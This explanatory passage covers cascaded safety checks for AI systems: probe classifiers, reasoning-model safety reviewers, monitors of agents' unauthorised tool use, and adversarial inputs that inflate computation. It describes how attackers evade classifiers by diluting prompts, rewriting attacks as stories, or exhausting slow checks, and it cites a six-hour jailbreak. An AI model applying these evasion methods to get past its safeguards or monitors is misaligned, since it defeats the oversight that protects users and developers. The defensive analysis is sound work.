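| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
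| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Probe chosen for the cascade | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Earlier attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The chosen probe had a weighted error of only 2.6% but missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. A cascade can recover the missed attacks that score between the two thresholds, but not those that score below both. The earlier attention probe did nearly as well on short attacks, but an attacker could have evaded it by adding enough harmless text. Kramár and colleagues fixed this mainly by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and taking the highest score, so that harmless text could not dilute the harmful part. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

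### A reasoning model as the slow check

OpenAI uses reasoning models for the second stage. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents open models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model, a flexibility that a trained defence lacks. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, is too slow to review everything, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers tuned to miss as little as possible select the content it reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some launches.

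A slow check is not necessarily more accurate than a fast one. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. A larger reasoning model doesn't always help either. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the 120-billion-parameter version scored 79.3% on a public test of toxic messages, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 79.9%. If a trained classifier does better on a familiar kind of input, sending that input to a slower model wastes computation and may make the answer worse.

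The first stage can also look for a topic instead of signs of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier decides only whether content concerns cybersecurity, and a safety reasoner then decides whether to block it. An attacker has to disguise the whole subject to avoid the second stage, but every legitimate security engineer triggers it. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

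Developers do not always limit their checks in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for unauthorised behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

### When the answer has a deadline

A slow check is useless if its answer arrives too late, which is a risk in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, where many machines flood a server with traffic and the defence has to act before the server fails. *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification With 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (Bragg, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) turns traffic into sequences of eight images that show it building up over time. A network trained on clean sequences classified only 55% correctly when an attacker altered the images. Adversarial training raised this to 98.5% against PGD attacks and 93% against FGSM attacks, while accuracy on clean sequences stayed at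 99%.

They also tested the images one at a time. Accuracy peaked between the fourth and sixth, so a system could often exit early, answering at the fourth image if it was confident and otherwise waiting for more. If it settled 80% of cases at the fourth image and the rest at the eighth, the average wait would be 3.8 intervals instead of 7.

The robustness figures may be unreliable. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so a higher score under PGD suggests the test could have been harder. The attacks also changed image pixels, but a real attacker controls the traffic and may be unable to produce those changes, or may find others.

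### Inputs designed to be expensive

The main objection to cascades is that an adversary can deliberately trigger the slow check. In the earlier system, the fast check takes 1 unit of computation, the slow check takes 1,500, and 1% of inputs normally reach the slow check. An input that reaches it takes 1,501 units in total, about 94 times the average. If 5% of all traffic comes from an attacker who always triggers the slow check, the share of inputs reaching it rises to about 6%, and the average computation per input rises from 16 units to 90.

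Delays can grow even faster than costs. In the simplest queueing model, if a checker can handle 10 inputs a second and receives 8, each input takes half a second on average, including the wait. At 9.5 inputs a second, the average rises to two seconds, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit. An attacker who adds less than a fifth to the load can therefore quadruple everyone's average delay.

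*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks of this kind on image recognition, language models and other systems. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks rely on volume, but here a single input of normal size can cause a lot of computation, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it. The final answer may also stay correct, and then a team that monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack. Language models that reason are especially exposed because the attacker can influence how long they reason. According to the survey, one innocent-looking prompt can trigger tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

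Early exits and similar shortcuts have the same weakness. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on image networks that drop unimportant parts of a picture as they process it. In one design, each part collects a score at every layer and drops out once its total reaches a threshold just below 1, such as 0.99. A part that collects 0.3 per layer drops out after four layers. If a small change to the image reduces this to 0.08, the part stays in for all 12 layers of the network. Attackers can find such changes with the same gradient methods they use to cause errors, by maximising computation instead of the loss.

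Adversarial training can also help. Goyal and colleagues describe a version that pastes patches designed to increase computation onto the training images, and adds new patches as the network changes. This made the network measurably more robust to such patches, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much computation a new attack could cause.

### Capping the work per input

A hard cap on the computation used for each input sets that limit. A system with low average computation is safe only while its inputs resemble the ones used to measure the average, and an attacker can change the inputs. With a cap, the designer knows the most computation any input can use and can provide enough capacity for it.

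The overhead of Anthropic's final cascade is nearly capped because its second stage is an ordinary classifier. If an attacker made every exchange trigger that stage, it would run about 18 times as often as now, and the overhead would rise from roughly 1% to perhaps 18%, which is still less than the first generation's constant overhead. A reasoning model, by contrast, needs an explicit limit on its tokens.

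The cap has to apply to what enters a slow step, as Gu and colleagues stress, because limiting the step's output may not save any computation. Many object detectors, for example, propose thousands of boxes and compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. With 10,000 boxes, there are about 50 million pairs. Admitting only 1,000 boxes reduces that to about 500,000, but reporting only the best 100 objects afterwards doesn't avoid any comparisons. Similarly, a limit on the length of a language model's answer does not limit its hidden reasoning.

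One proposal for the image networks is to cap the number of parts that each layer processes, based on the average for clean images. Goyal and colleagues report that this limits computation under attack and keeps most of the computational savings on clean images. However, the network has to discard the excess parts, either at random or by a simple measure of confidence, and may discard some that it needs.

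When a cascade reaches its cap, choosing a response is harder because the input is suspicious and the check is unfinished. If the system accepts the input, an attacker who can exhaust the check gets through. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and 0.1% of both attacks and legitimate inputs reach the cap. An input that reaches the cap is then no more likely to be an attack than any other. If attackers learn that the system accepts such inputs and get half of their attacks to the cap, about 83% of the inputs that reach it will be attacks. The designer should therefore assume that attackers know the response when choosing it, rather than base the choice on past traffic.

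Refusing the input is safer when a missed attack would do serious harm, but it blocks legitimate users whose inputs are unusually difficult. There are several responses in between:

- The system can use a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this for suspicious traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, which goes to GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a similar switch to smaller models when users reach their usage limits.
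- It can pause and ask a person. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action. In the programming interface, where there may be nobody to ask, the task stops.
- It can answer now and finish the check later. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way to avoid delays. This suits a forum post that a moderator can remove, but not a payment that nobody can reverse.

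Even with a cap on each input, an attacker can send many inputs that each reach the cap, so the system also needs a total budget for the slow check. If all users share that budget and the system refuses whatever exceeds it, one attacker can use it up and shut out everyone else. Separate budgets for each account prevent this, unless the attacker can easily open many accounts.
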